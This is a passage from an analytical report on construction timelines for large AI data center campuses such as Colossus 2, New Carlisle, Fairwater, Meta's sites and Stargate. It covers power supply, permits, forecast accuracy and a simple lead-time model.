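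By September 8, the site had 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, but workers had not fully connected the turbines. The turbines appeared connected on October 19, the date Epoch AI gives for first operation. The turbine work may well have determined when the site opened, although satellite images can't show how far along rack installation was.

| Date | IT power | Facility power at a factor of 1.4 |
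|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | 686 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Late November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,744 MW |

Facility power thus passed a gigawatt between April 6 and June 15, 2026, 13 to 15.5 months after land clearing. Using a factor of 1.2 doesn't change that range. Epoch AI had expected it to take 12 months.

The evidence for the June estimate is fairly good. SpaceX's prospectus for its share sale lists about 210 MW of computing equipment in the first cluster, 220 MW in the second and more than 400 MW in the next expansion. Epoch AI checked these figures against the equipment outside and found enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW.

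Musk announced in January 2026 that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. Satellite images at the time showed cooling for only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. His announcement was at least two and a half months early.

Epoch AI's November 6 ranking still listed 946 MW, and its late November figure is 300 MW higher. IT power alone therefore passed a gigawatt sometime after mid-June, no more than 21 months after land clearing.

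#### The grid arrives

On November 29, 2026, Musk wrote that SpaceX was connecting the campus to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, at 500,000 volts, which he said would add almost a gigawatt. TVA has given no figure, and the last approval on record was for a little over 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on December 1 that the connection was live.

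If so, the grid connection took 21 months from land clearing. That is fast for a large connection, but the first cluster had already been open for 13 months.

Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* cites Cleanview's estimate that AI data centers earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, the capacity that xAI had running before grid power arrived would have been worth $6 billion to $8 billion. The early start was probably worth the money, since buying all of the site's turbines new, at $2,500 per kilowatt, would have cost about $4.4 billion, and xAI rented many of them.

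#### The dispute over the turbines

Mississippi regulators decided that portable turbines could run for up to a year without an air permit. By July 2026 they counted 69 temporary turbines at Southaven, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged. Together the turbines could produce about 1,775 MW.

The civil rights organization NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued on April 14, 2026. They allege that xAI installed and operated 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without the required permits or pollution controls, according to *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026). The turbines allegedly emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. That would be about 20 times the 250-ton threshold that the developers of Project Jupiter tried to stay under.

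In June the US Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19 and rejected xAI's own motion on October 30. She ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to CNBC reporting quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

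Under the one-year exemption, any turbine that began running in August 2025 would have reached the limit in August 2026. Mississippi has permitted 41 turbines at the site, according to *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026).

If the court ordered all the turbines off, Musk's gigawatt of grid power would cover a little over half of the facility power Colossus 2 can now draw. If TVA supplies much less than a gigawatt, most of the campus would then have to shut down.

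### New Carlisle

Amazon built its New Carlisle campus for Anthropic and equipped it with its own Trainium2 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, land clearing began on February 9, 2024, and the first seven buildings were operational by June 23, 2025.

Amazon counts from September 2024, when it says construction began, and says seven buildings were running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). The seven-month figure looks like a record mainly because it leaves out the first seven months of work on the site. Measured from land clearing, the build would have taken about 14 months, close to Epoch AI's 16.

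Amazon called the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when about 500,000 chips were running, but Epoch AI matches that number to only the first seven of about 30 planned buildings.

More buildings then opened in batches:

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW |
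| March 2028, expected | 32 | 1,925 MW |

Facility power passed a gigawatt with the March 2026 batch, 25 months after land clearing. The October date is less certain because Epoch AI estimated it by adding four months, for commissioning and missing cooling equipment, to the date the roofs were probably finished.

The New Carlisle campus cools its halls directly with outside air, so contractors didn't have to install the rows of chillers that delayed Vineland and Denton. Epoch AI's images show backup generators but no main power plant, which suggests that the site runs on the grid. New Carlisle is therefore the best example here of a fast build without a large reused building or a fleet of rented turbines.

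However, its chips provide only about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Fairwater is Microsoft's standard design for large AI data centers. The first two sites each took at least 30 months to open.

At Fairwater Atlanta, which the developer QTS built for Microsoft, land clearing began in April 2023 and the first two buildings opened in October 2025. One of them looked ready earlier, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* counts them as opening together because the design pairs the buildings. By mid-February 2026 the fourth building had its roof and apparently all its mechanical equipment, but it took about four more months to become operational. Epoch AI thinks it was still being commissioned in May.

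Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates land clearing at the site to July 2023. The first building's cooling equipment and backup generators looked complete in satellite images in September 2025, but the building did not go into operation until April 16, 2026, almost seven months later.

Some of the earlier time may have gone into redesign. Microsoft has disclosed that Atlanta uses GB200s, and Nvidia didn't announce the GB200 rack until March 2024, at least eight months after contractors started work at both sites.

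w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* calls the Wisconsin opening early. In September 2025, however, Microsoft planned to start operations there in early 2026, according to Heise's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center*. April was about on time by that plan. It was early only against an older plan that had both southern buildings finished by late 2026, and Epoch AI expects the second one in February 2027.

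### Finished buildings without power at Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta's campuses took the longest, and at both of them buildings are ready before their power plants.

Meta's Prometheus campus is a mixture of ordinary data centers, rented buildings and tents spread across a business park in New Albany, Ohio. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* starts its timeline in April 2022, when land clearing began for the first two buildings. This makes construction look slower than it was, because Meta added much of the campus later. Land clearing for five of the northern tents began around June 2025, and all five had roofs by January 2026.

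The tents then could not start running until gas plants were ready to power them. On August 31, 2026, an infrared drone video showed heat rising from four of the six tents connected to a plant called Socrates South. The plant was running at about 69% of its 200 MW capacity, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating. Twelve more tents to the north looked complete but had no gas power.

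Epoch AI expected six of those twelve tents to start by November 30, when a second plant was due to be fully running. Its current figure of 676 MW for Prometheus includes those six. The figure may be too high, because it comes from planning documents and September drone images of turbines that were in place but not yet operating. The last six tents will probably not start until another plant is ready in the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the tents were built.

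Hyperion faces an even longer wait for power. Land clearing began in December 2024, and by September 2026 three buildings were complete and their cooling was almost installed. But Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now projects that the campus will open at the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy plans to have two gas plants ready beside it. The first buildings could be empty for more than two years.

Epoch AI has changed its estimate several times:

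| Date of estimate | What Epoch AI expected |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | First phase in January 2028, completion date unclear |
| June 2026 | 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 |
| Early November 2026 | 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,117 MW at the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW at the end of 2029 |

The latest dates assume that the buildings need the new power plants. Entergy might supply part of the campus sooner from its existing grid. Meta would also benefit from the delay because it could install chips that don't exist yet. Epoch AI projects about 2,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt there, twice as many as at Colossus 2.

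Meta's long-term target is larger still, at 5 GW of IT capacity, according to the state agency Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta has also bought 1,400 acres next to the original 2,250. Less than half of the campus would therefore be complete even at the end of 2029.

### How Epoch AI's forecasts turned out

In November 2025, Epoch AI published dates for several of these campuses. The dates are a useful test of outside estimates, which are often the best information available.

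| Forecast | Expected | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle reaches 1 GW | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 reaches 1 GW | February 2026 | April to June 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta reaches 1 GW | March 2026 | About 760 MW since June 2026 | No date |
| Fairwater Wisconsin opens its first phase | March 2026 | April 16, 2026 | About 1 month |
| Prometheus reaches 1 GW | May 2026 | Now expected in July 2027 | 14 months |
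| Fairwater Wisconsin is complete | September 2027 | Now expected in May 2028 | 8 months |
| Hyperion opens its first phase | January 2028 | Now expected at the end of 2028 | 11 months |

By the same calculation, Abilene passed a gigawatt around the start of November 2026, though it was due to do so in July. In May, Quartz (2026) was still reporting that five gigawatt-scale data centers would come online during the year, but three had done so by late November.

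Every forecast date was too early. The smallest errors are within the three-month margin that Epoch AI gives for record-holding sites, but its New Carlisle forecast was two months off despite being made only about two months ahead. The largest errors are for Meta's two campuses, whose openings depend on new gas plants that satellite images of the data centers don't show.

Two of the rows are hard to score. Epoch AI had called Atlanta a borderline case, and the campus's four buildings now appear to fall short of a gigawatt even with a factor of 1.4, so the error was mostly about size. Two more buildings are under construction there, but their tenant is unknown. In Wisconsin, Microsoft replaced its original plan for the northern area with a nine-building design, so the new completion date is for a different project.

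Prometheus also shows that published dates can be revised even after they have passed. In June 2026, Epoch AI's data credited the campus with about 760,000 H100-equivalents as of May 28, which would have made it the largest in the world. The current version gives 419,000 for that date because the tents were not yet running.

Epoch AI predicted the eventual size of Colossus 2 more accurately. It forecast 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the late November estimate is 1.475 million.

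If a campus already has its power supply, it would be sensible to add two to four months to a near-term forecast like these. If it depends on an unfinished power plant, a year's delay is quite possible. Eight forecasts from one organization are a small sample, though.

### What the fast projects gave up

Both Colossus sites began with an existing building and used generators that xAI could get quickly. New Carlisle had neither advantage, but its cooling design was simple and its owner supplied the chips. All three sites opened in stages, with chips running before the whole site was ready.

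xAI paid for its speed in several ways:

- **Cost.** It bought or rented some equipment that it later replaced, including the first chillers at Colossus 1. Cleanview puts its spending on Tesla batteries at $430 million in 2025 alone. Epoch AI's cost estimates can't show the full premium, because they apply similar costs per gigawatt to every site.
- **Efficiency.** Small turbines generally use more gas per kilowatt-hour than a large modern plant. xAI has ordered five large turbines totaling 1.9 GW, presumably to replace many of the small ones.
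- **Permits.** The Southaven turbines started before xAI had settled the question of air permits, and a court could still restrict them. At Colossus 1, the permit for gas turbines dates from July 2025, a year after the first generators arrived, and the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed it.
- **Uniform hardware.** Colossus 1 contains H100s, H200s and about 30,000 newer GB200s, because xAI installed what it could get at each stage. Saleem, writing for Wccftech, links this mixture to SpaceX's decision to rent the site out. In a single training job, the H100s could hold back the GB200s.

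The effect on reliability is harder to judge because xAI hasn't published how often power or cooling problems interrupt its training. Gaffney describes a constant drone inside nearby homes despite a $7 million sound wall.

Amazon's campus took twice as long to open as Colossus 2, but it reached a gigawatt of facility power at least two weeks sooner because Amazon had started a year earlier.

### Chinese campuses

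The largest Chinese sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* are much smaller: 197 MW of IT power at Huawei's campus in Wuhu, 170 MW at its campus in Horinger, and 118 MW at a site in Ulanqab that opened around November 1, 2026. Horinger has about 14% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only about 5% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less work per megawatt. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) suggests that SpaceX may now build faster than its Chinese competitors, but this is hard to check because Epoch AI's records don't give land-clearing dates for the Chinese sites.

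## Stargate: what was announced and what was running

In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to build 10 GW of computing infrastructure for OpenAI at a cost of $500 billion over four years. In November 2026, 22 months later, Abilene was the only one of the program's seven US campuses known to be running. It had roughly 824 MW of IT power, which was 8% of the goal if the 10 GW refers to IT power. If the 10 GW refers to facility power, Abilene's share was 12%.

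### How the plan changed

The partners promised to deploy an initial $100 billion immediately, according to Quantilus' *AI Megaproject Alert*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, wrote that "they don't actually have the money", according to aggregoctt's *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas*. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* says that by the summer of 2025 the joint venture had reportedly signed no contracts, and Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank.

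Most of the planned capacity came through separate deals instead. In July 2025 Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW of capacity for OpenAI in a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years. In September the partners named five more sites. Oracle would finance three of them and oversee their construction, according to New York Times reporting cited by SiliconANGLE (2025). SoftBank took the other two. A seventh US site, in Michigan, followed that autumn.

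The announced capacity grew much faster than the capacity in use:

| Date | Announced | IT power running at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Goal of 10 GW | None |
| End of September 2025 | Nearly 7 GW planned | 103 MW |
| Later in autumn 2025 | Over 8 GW planned | 103 MW |
| April 2026 | Over 9 GW planned at seven US sites | 206 MW |
| August 2026 | Lease for a 10 GW campus | 412 MW |

The announced totals don't all cover the same things. For example, the 7 GW figure includes OpenAI's existing projects with CoreWeave, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank Unveil 5 New Stargate AI Data Center Sites*.

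The August lease is with SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026). That campus alone would be as large as the whole original goal. In the same month, a problem with the utility forced OpenAI to delay another project, a $20 billion data center near the Georgia coast (Skibell, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*, 2026).

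### Who builds and owns each site

OpenAI uses every site but doesn't own the buildings or the chips. The capacities below are facility power and come from Epoch AI's April 2026 report.

| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Power source | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | Grid and on-site gas | 1.2 GW |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | On-site gas | 2.0 GW |
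| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | Stack and BorderPlex | Oracle | On-site gas | 2.2 GW |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | Mostly new plants and storage built by SB Energy | 1.2 GW |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | Grid | 1.3 GW |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | Grid, with batteries | 1.4 GW |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Grid, probably | Up to 0.3 GW |

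At most sites, Oracle leases the buildings from the developer, fills them with chips and sells the computing power to OpenAI. At Milam, however, OpenAI leases the first building directly from SB Energy, according to the data center directory Baxtel.

### Abilene, building by building

Contractors began clearing land for Abilene's first two buildings on May 31, 2024, almost eight months before the Stargate announcement. The campus has eight buildings of about 103 MW each, and Epoch AI dates their openings as follows:

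| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Satellite image, Crusoe announcement |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | State filing, satellite images |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Oracle post, satellite images |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle earnings call |
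| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Comparison with an earlier building |

Crusoe said on September 30, 2025, that the two-building first phase was live, but Epoch AI counted only one building because trucks and construction equipment were still around the other.

The November figure has the weakest support. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings on its September earnings call. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 looked about the same in March 2026 as Building 3 had the previous September. It expected Building 3 to open seven months after the September image, so it estimated that Building 8 would open seven months after the March one. It has since moved Building 3's opening from April to May 23, and the same reasoning would now put Building 8's opening at about November 18. The campus had therefore probably reached 824 MW by late November, but Oracle has confirmed only 618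 MW.

#### How much was running in spring 2026

Epoch AI's April 17 report put Abilene at 0.6 GW, half of the planned 1.2 GW. Epoch AI corrected the figure to 0.3 GW on April 23 because Oracle had just posted that 200 MW was operational.

The correction agrees with the later data. Two buildings have 206 MW of IT power, and multiplying by 1.4 gives 288 MW of facility power, or about 0.3 GW. Four buildings need 577 MW, or about 0.6 GW. Abilene therefore reached the halfway point in late May, five weeks later than originally reported.

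### How long Abilene took

The answer depends heavily on whether the clock starts with the land clearing or the announcement:

| Milestone | Since land clearing, May 2024 | Since the announcement, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Early training, by July 22, 2025 | 14 months | 6 months |
| First building fully operational | 16 months | 8 months |
| Six of eight buildings delivered | 27 months | 20 months |
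| All eight buildings operational, by estimate | 29 months | 21 months |

Abilene opened eight months after Stargate was announced, the same time xAI took to open Colossus 2. But it opened 16 months after land clearing, the same as Amazon's New Carlisle campus. The comparison with New Carlisle is fairer because both campuses started from cleared land.

Even the 16-month figure excludes some of the preparation. The site's first substation dates from 2022, so someone had arranged a large power supply there more than two and a half years before the first building opened.

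The first two buildings on the campus took 19 months from land clearing, and the other six opened within the next 11. Contractors had been working on those six in parallel and had already put the roof on Building 4 by September 2025.

### What shortened the work

The old substation was probably the biggest help. After an expansion in 2024, it could supply about 200 MW, enough for the first building, which needs about 144 MW including cooling. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists Lancium, which sells powered land, among the project's partners. Crusoe therefore started with land that already had a power connection.

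On-site gas mattered more for the later buildings. When the first building opened, five gas turbines were in place and five more were under construction. Epoch AI considers the old substation sufficient for two buildings, but at a factor of 1.4 the two buildings would need up to 288 MW, so the turbines may have covered part of the load. A second substation, with a capacity of 1 GW, looked nearly complete in January 2026 and complete in July, and the campus could keep growing in the meantime.

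Repeating one building eight times also let Crusoe reuse its plans and order the same equipment in bulk, but it is less clear that the later buildings went up faster. Epoch AI notes that if Buildings 3 and 4 opened in May 2026, they would have taken about 16 months from land clearing, as Building 1 did. This comparison is partly circular because Epoch AI also used it to support the May date, but it doesn't suggest that the later buildings were quicker.

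### The expansion that went to Microsoft

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW. By April 2026 it had decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighboring 900 MW site with Crusoe as the developer.

Epoch AI gives no further reason for OpenAI's decision. Access to newer chips probably doesn't explain it, because the expansion should also open with recent chips. In data from mid-2026, Epoch AI projects that the expansion will have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 50% more than OpenAI's eight buildings, and use less power.

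The decision may have delayed OpenAI by a few months. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's first capacity in September 2027 and all of it by November 2027. OpenAI's next large campus, Shackelford, should open its first building a month earlier, but will not reach 900 MW of facility power until March 2028.

Epoch AI's first record of work on the expansion dates from November 2025, so the first part would take at least 22 months. That is six months longer than the same developer took for Abilene's first building next door.

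### The dispute over Shackelford

In August 2025 Vantage promised to deliver Shackelford's first building in the second half of 2026. In spring 2026 the Financial Times reported that satellite analysts at SynMax doubted it would meet that date. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with clear signs of construction on only one.

According to Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment*, SynMax thought the first building could be handed over in December 2026 at the earliest, and that the end of 2027 was likely if the work went at the typical pace. index.vn's *Billions cannot buy time* instead gives December 2027 as SynMax's earliest date. Longport's version is more believable, because Tom's Hardware also reports that SynMax considered a handover by the end of 2026 possible.

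The companies denied any delay. OpenAI said that "our historic data center build-out is on schedule", and Oracle said that each data center it was developing for OpenAI was on time.

A satellite image from April 14 showed more progress than SynMax had described. Steel frames were going up for three buildings, and workers were putting the roof on the first. Epoch AI still had no newer image of the site in August, so there is little public evidence of what happened over the summer.

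State filings list February 2027 as the end of construction, two months after Vantage's deadline. Epoch AI expects the building to start operating in August 2027, more than seven months later than its earlier estimate of January 2027.

December 2027 looks too late for the handover. Abilene's first building was fully operational about ten months after its shell was complete. If Shackelford's first roof was finished by the end of June 2026, the same interval would put the building in operation around the end of April 2027, and the handover has to come before that. But Vantage's promise also looks slightly optimistic, unless it hands over an unfinished building. A handover in early 2027 and operation in the middle of the year would fit most of the evidence.

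### The other US sites

Here is Epoch AI's April table brought up to date with later filings, images and news:

| Site | Land clearing | Latest evidence | First building | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | May 2024 | Oracle confirmed six of eight buildings in September 2026 | Running since September 2025 | November 2026, by estimate |
| Shackelford | August 2025 | Roofing on the first building, April 2026 | August 2027 | November 2028 |
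| Project Jupiter | Late 2025 | Still without a gas pipeline, autumn 2026 | 2027 to 2029 | 2028 or later |
| Milam | September 2025 | Roofing on the first building, March 2026 | Handover due by October 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington | January 2026 | Two buildings half roofed, July 2026 | Third quarter of 2028 | End of 2028 |
| Saline | December 2025 | Groundbreaking, reported in June 2026 | No separate date | End of 2028 |
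| Lordstown | Late 2025 | Some cleared land, February 2026 | No date | No date |

The estimates are less precise than the repeated completion date of late 2028 suggests, because Epoch AI simply chose a cautious date for Milam and Saline.

#### Milam

SB Energy describes Milam as a "fast-build" site. Land clearing began on September 27, 2025, four days after the partners named the location. By late March 2026, the first building had steel and part of a roof. SynMax considered this progress slow because it could see only one building under construction. SB Energy replied that Milam was on pace to be among the fastest-built data centers of its kind.

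Both may be right, because SynMax looked at the whole campus and SB Energy may have meant the first building. A handover in October 2026 would have come 13 months after land clearing. If fitting out the building then takes six months, as Epoch AI allows at Shackelford, it would open in April 2027, about 19 months after land clearing. That would be fast, though three months slower than Abilene.

OpenAI had said that Milam and Lordstown together could grow to 1.5 GW by 2027. For the whole campus, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* starts from a typical time of 2 to 2.5 years between land clearing and reaching a gigawatt, which would suggest about January 2028. It then adds a year because delays are more common than early finishes.

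#### Port Washington

Vantage broke ground at Port Washington in January 2026. The plan includes $175 million of water and power infrastructure for the area, according to Construction Dive. About 70% of the electricity is supposed to come from solar, wind and batteries.

The first two buildings were about half roofed by July 24, according to Epoch AI's reading of satellite images in *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. Baxtel lists the first three buildings for the third quarter of 2028, about two years later. Equipping a hall shouldn't take nearly that long, so either the schedule has a lot of slack or something else will delay the buildings, most likely the electricity supply.

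#### Saline

The Saline campus will have three buildings on 250 acres. According to TechInformed, the utility DTE will serve the campus from existing transmission lines, and the project will pay for new batteries. Using existing lines should avoid the long wait for new ones. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* reports that DTE is due to provide the full load in December 2027 but can extend the deadline by a year, and Epoch AI assumes it will.

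In *Expanding Stargate to Michigan*, OpenAI expected construction to begin in early 2026. Satellite images show clearing from December 4, 2025, and Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, reported the groundbreaking in June 2026. Measured to the end of 2028, the project takes 37 months from the start of clearing and 31 months from the groundbreaking.

#### Lordstown

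Lordstown is mainly a factory where SoftBank and Foxconn will make AI servers and data center equipment. Contractors have cleared some land, but in February 2026 there was no sign of a large data center. By April, the town had banned future data centers. Power for the site would probably come from the existing factory's substation. Even at its full 0.3 GW, the site would add only about 3% to Stargate's US capacity.

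### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Stargate also has a 1 GW campus in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati AI company G42 is paying for the buildings, its subsidiary Khazna is developing them, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the site, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. When the partners announced the campus, they had settled only the first 200 MW, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI commits to giant U.A.E. data center in global expansion*.

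Land clearing for Stargate UAE began in June 2025. The companies later aimed to open the first 200 MW in the third quarter of 2026, according to UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the opening at December 1, 2026, 18 months after clearing began, and the full gigawatt in January 2028.

That December date shouldn't count as evidence that the buildings are running. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image, from November 2025, shows two partly finished buildings. Epoch AI estimated the rest by comparing them with another UAE data center, in Ajman, which was more than a year late.

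Chip supply could also become a limit. Reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire about 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year for the country. Each 103 MW building at Abilene needed about 50,000 chips, so at that rate a year's allowance would fill only the first 200 MW. The same number of newer chips would fill more capacity because each draws more power, but reaching a gigawatt by January 2028 would probably still require a larger allowance.

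### Faster campuses or more of them

Stargate mainly started many campuses at once. Between August 2025 and January 2026, work began at six US sites with a combined planned capacity of about 8.4 GW. Building them one after another at Abilene's pace of 29 months each would have taken more than 14 years.

There is little sign that the program shortened the schedule of any single campus. Contractors had started work at Abilene, its fastest campus, before Stargate existed. At the later US sites, the time from land clearing to first opening ranges from about 19 months at Milam, if the handover was on time, to at least 30 months at Port Washington. Abilene's 29 months to a gigawatt of facility power is well within Epoch AI's range of 1 to 3.6 years.

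Some of the later dates are deliberately cautious, so the gap may shrink. Stargate may also have saved time before land clearing, which satellite images can't show. A promise of years of rent from Oracle or OpenAI makes it easier for a developer to borrow, and at Milam bulldozers started work within days of the announcement. But without the dates of the investment decisions, nobody outside the companies can measure the time saved.

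Starting many campuses at once doesn't produce much capacity in the first two years, either. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were looking for data centers of just 20 to 30 MW to use while they waited for the gigawatt projects. It would take at least four such sites to match one building at Abilene.

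## Which step sets the finishing date

Technicians can't bring up a cluster until it has a building, power and chips. A developer can work on all three at once, so the finishing date depends on whichever is ready last:

Lead time = max(site and permits + building, power, chips) + installation and testing

"Max" means the largest of the three values in brackets. Site and building count as one value because contractors can't start before the developer has land and permits. Installation and testing come afterwards because they need all three.

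### A worked schedule

The numbers below are an illustration, rounded to keep the arithmetic simple. They count from the day the company commits the money:

- Site and permits take 6 months, and the building takes another 14.
- On-site turbines take 24 months to arrive and start producing power.
- Chips take 15 months.
- Installation and testing take 4 months.

max(6 + 14, 24, 15) + 4 = 28 months

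The turbines set the finishing date. The building is ready in month 20 and could be four months late without delaying the cluster, while the chips could be nine months late. The total of 28 months is realistic for a frontier campus. Excluding the six months for site and permits, it is 22 months, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of under two years for the largest sites.

Changing one or two of the numbers gives very different results:

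| Case | Site and building | Power | Chips | Lead time | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | 20 months | 24 months | 15 months | 28 months | Turbines |
| Turbines six months faster | 20 months | 18 months | 15 months | 24 months | Building |
| Waiting for the grid | 20 months | 48 months | 15 months | 52 months | Grid |
| Reused building with power | 6 months | None | 15 months | 19 months | Chips |
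| Reused building with power, chips already on order | 6 months | None | 6 months | 10 months | Building and chips |

Getting the turbines six months sooner saves only four months, because the building then becomes the slowest part. To finish before month 24, the developer would also have to speed up construction. A month saved on installation and testing always shortens the lead time by a month, but at most four months can be saved there.

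At Colossus 1, which reused an existing building, the chips set the finishing date. xAI could start training about four months after construction began only because its chips were already in production. Instead of building, a company can rent a cluster that is already running. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay about $920 million a month, or more than $8,000 per GPU, for 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 through June 2029.

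#### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that work on power starts on the first day. A company can reserve turbines before it has a site, but many grid operators want proof that it controls the land. If it must spend the six months on site and permits before it can apply for a grid connection, the 52 months become 58.

On a campus that opens in stages, the first building may need only a tenth of the total power, which a few rented generators or an old substation can supply. Construction can then determine when the first stage opens, while the wait for power can determine when the last one does.

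The formula also treats every duration as certain. Suppose the building, power and chips are all due in the same month, and each has an 80% chance of being ready by then. If their delays are independent, the chance that all three are ready on time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Shared risks, such as a shortage of electricians that could delay both the building and the power plant, raise that chance, but not above 80%. The project therefore has a 20% to 49% chance of being late. Giving the building and the chips a few months of float improves the odds considerably.

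### Surveys of late projects

#### Sightline Climate, now called Currence

According to Latitude Media, Sightline Climate forecast in February 2026 that 30% to 50% of the capacity due that year would be late. The forecast covered about 140 projects worldwide, totaling at least 16 GW, from a database of 777 projects larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since January 2024. About 5 GW of that capacity was under construction, and a quarter of the projects had not disclosed a power source.

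The range was a projection from 2025 delays, not a count of late projects. In a passage that TMIA reposted, Sightline pointed to the 26% that slipped in 2025 and another 10% of projects that moved their dates "without much notice", and said that 30% to 50% for 2026 "wouldn't be surprising" given this record.

Sightline's forecast doesn't fit well with its own construction figures. If half of the 16 GW were late, 8 GW would still open on time, but only 5 GW was under construction in February. The remaining 3 GW would have had to start and finish within about ten months, and Sightline puts the typical build time at 12 to 18 months. Either Sightline had missed a good deal of construction or its forecast was too optimistic.

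In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that the research firm Currence was tracking 777 projects totaling 190 GW, with 16 GW due in 2026, 5 GW under construction and 30% to 50% likely to be late. These are the February figures from Sightline, whose founders announced in June that it was becoming Currence (Zou and Taylor, *The IPO boom is back, baby! #300*). The July figures therefore don't confirm the February ones, and the 5 GW figure for capacity "currently" under construction was five months out of date.

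#### SynMax

SynMax's data are independent of Sightline's. On April 16, 2026, the Financial Times used them to report that almost 40% of US data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Tom's Hardware adds that these delays were longer than three months.

SynMax uses satellite images to find when land clearing starts and when the first structure goes up. It then estimates an opening date from how long earlier projects took. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* says the company uses no interviews or permits. Tom's Hardware describes checks against both, so the Financial Times presumably added them.

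The company published its estimates for four buildings, which it identifies by code:

| Building | Land clearing | First structure | Promised opening | SynMax's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC01 | September 2025 | March 2026 | June 30, 2026 | April 2027 | 10 months late |
| CLT04 | March 2026 | None by April 23, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | December 2027 | 17 months late |
| CMH-02-1 | July 2025 | November 2025 | June 30, 2026 | December 2026 | 6 months late |
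| CMH-02-2 | February 2026 | March 2026 | December 31, 2027 | May 2027 | 8 months early |

To meet their promised dates, the three late buildings would have had to open between 3.5 and 12 months after land clearing. Abilene's first building took 16 months, with some of its power already in place. SynMax expects all four buildings to take between 14 and 21 months, which is normal or even fast, so the three are late mainly because the promised dates were too early. All three had the same end-of-quarter date, which may have been a placeholder.

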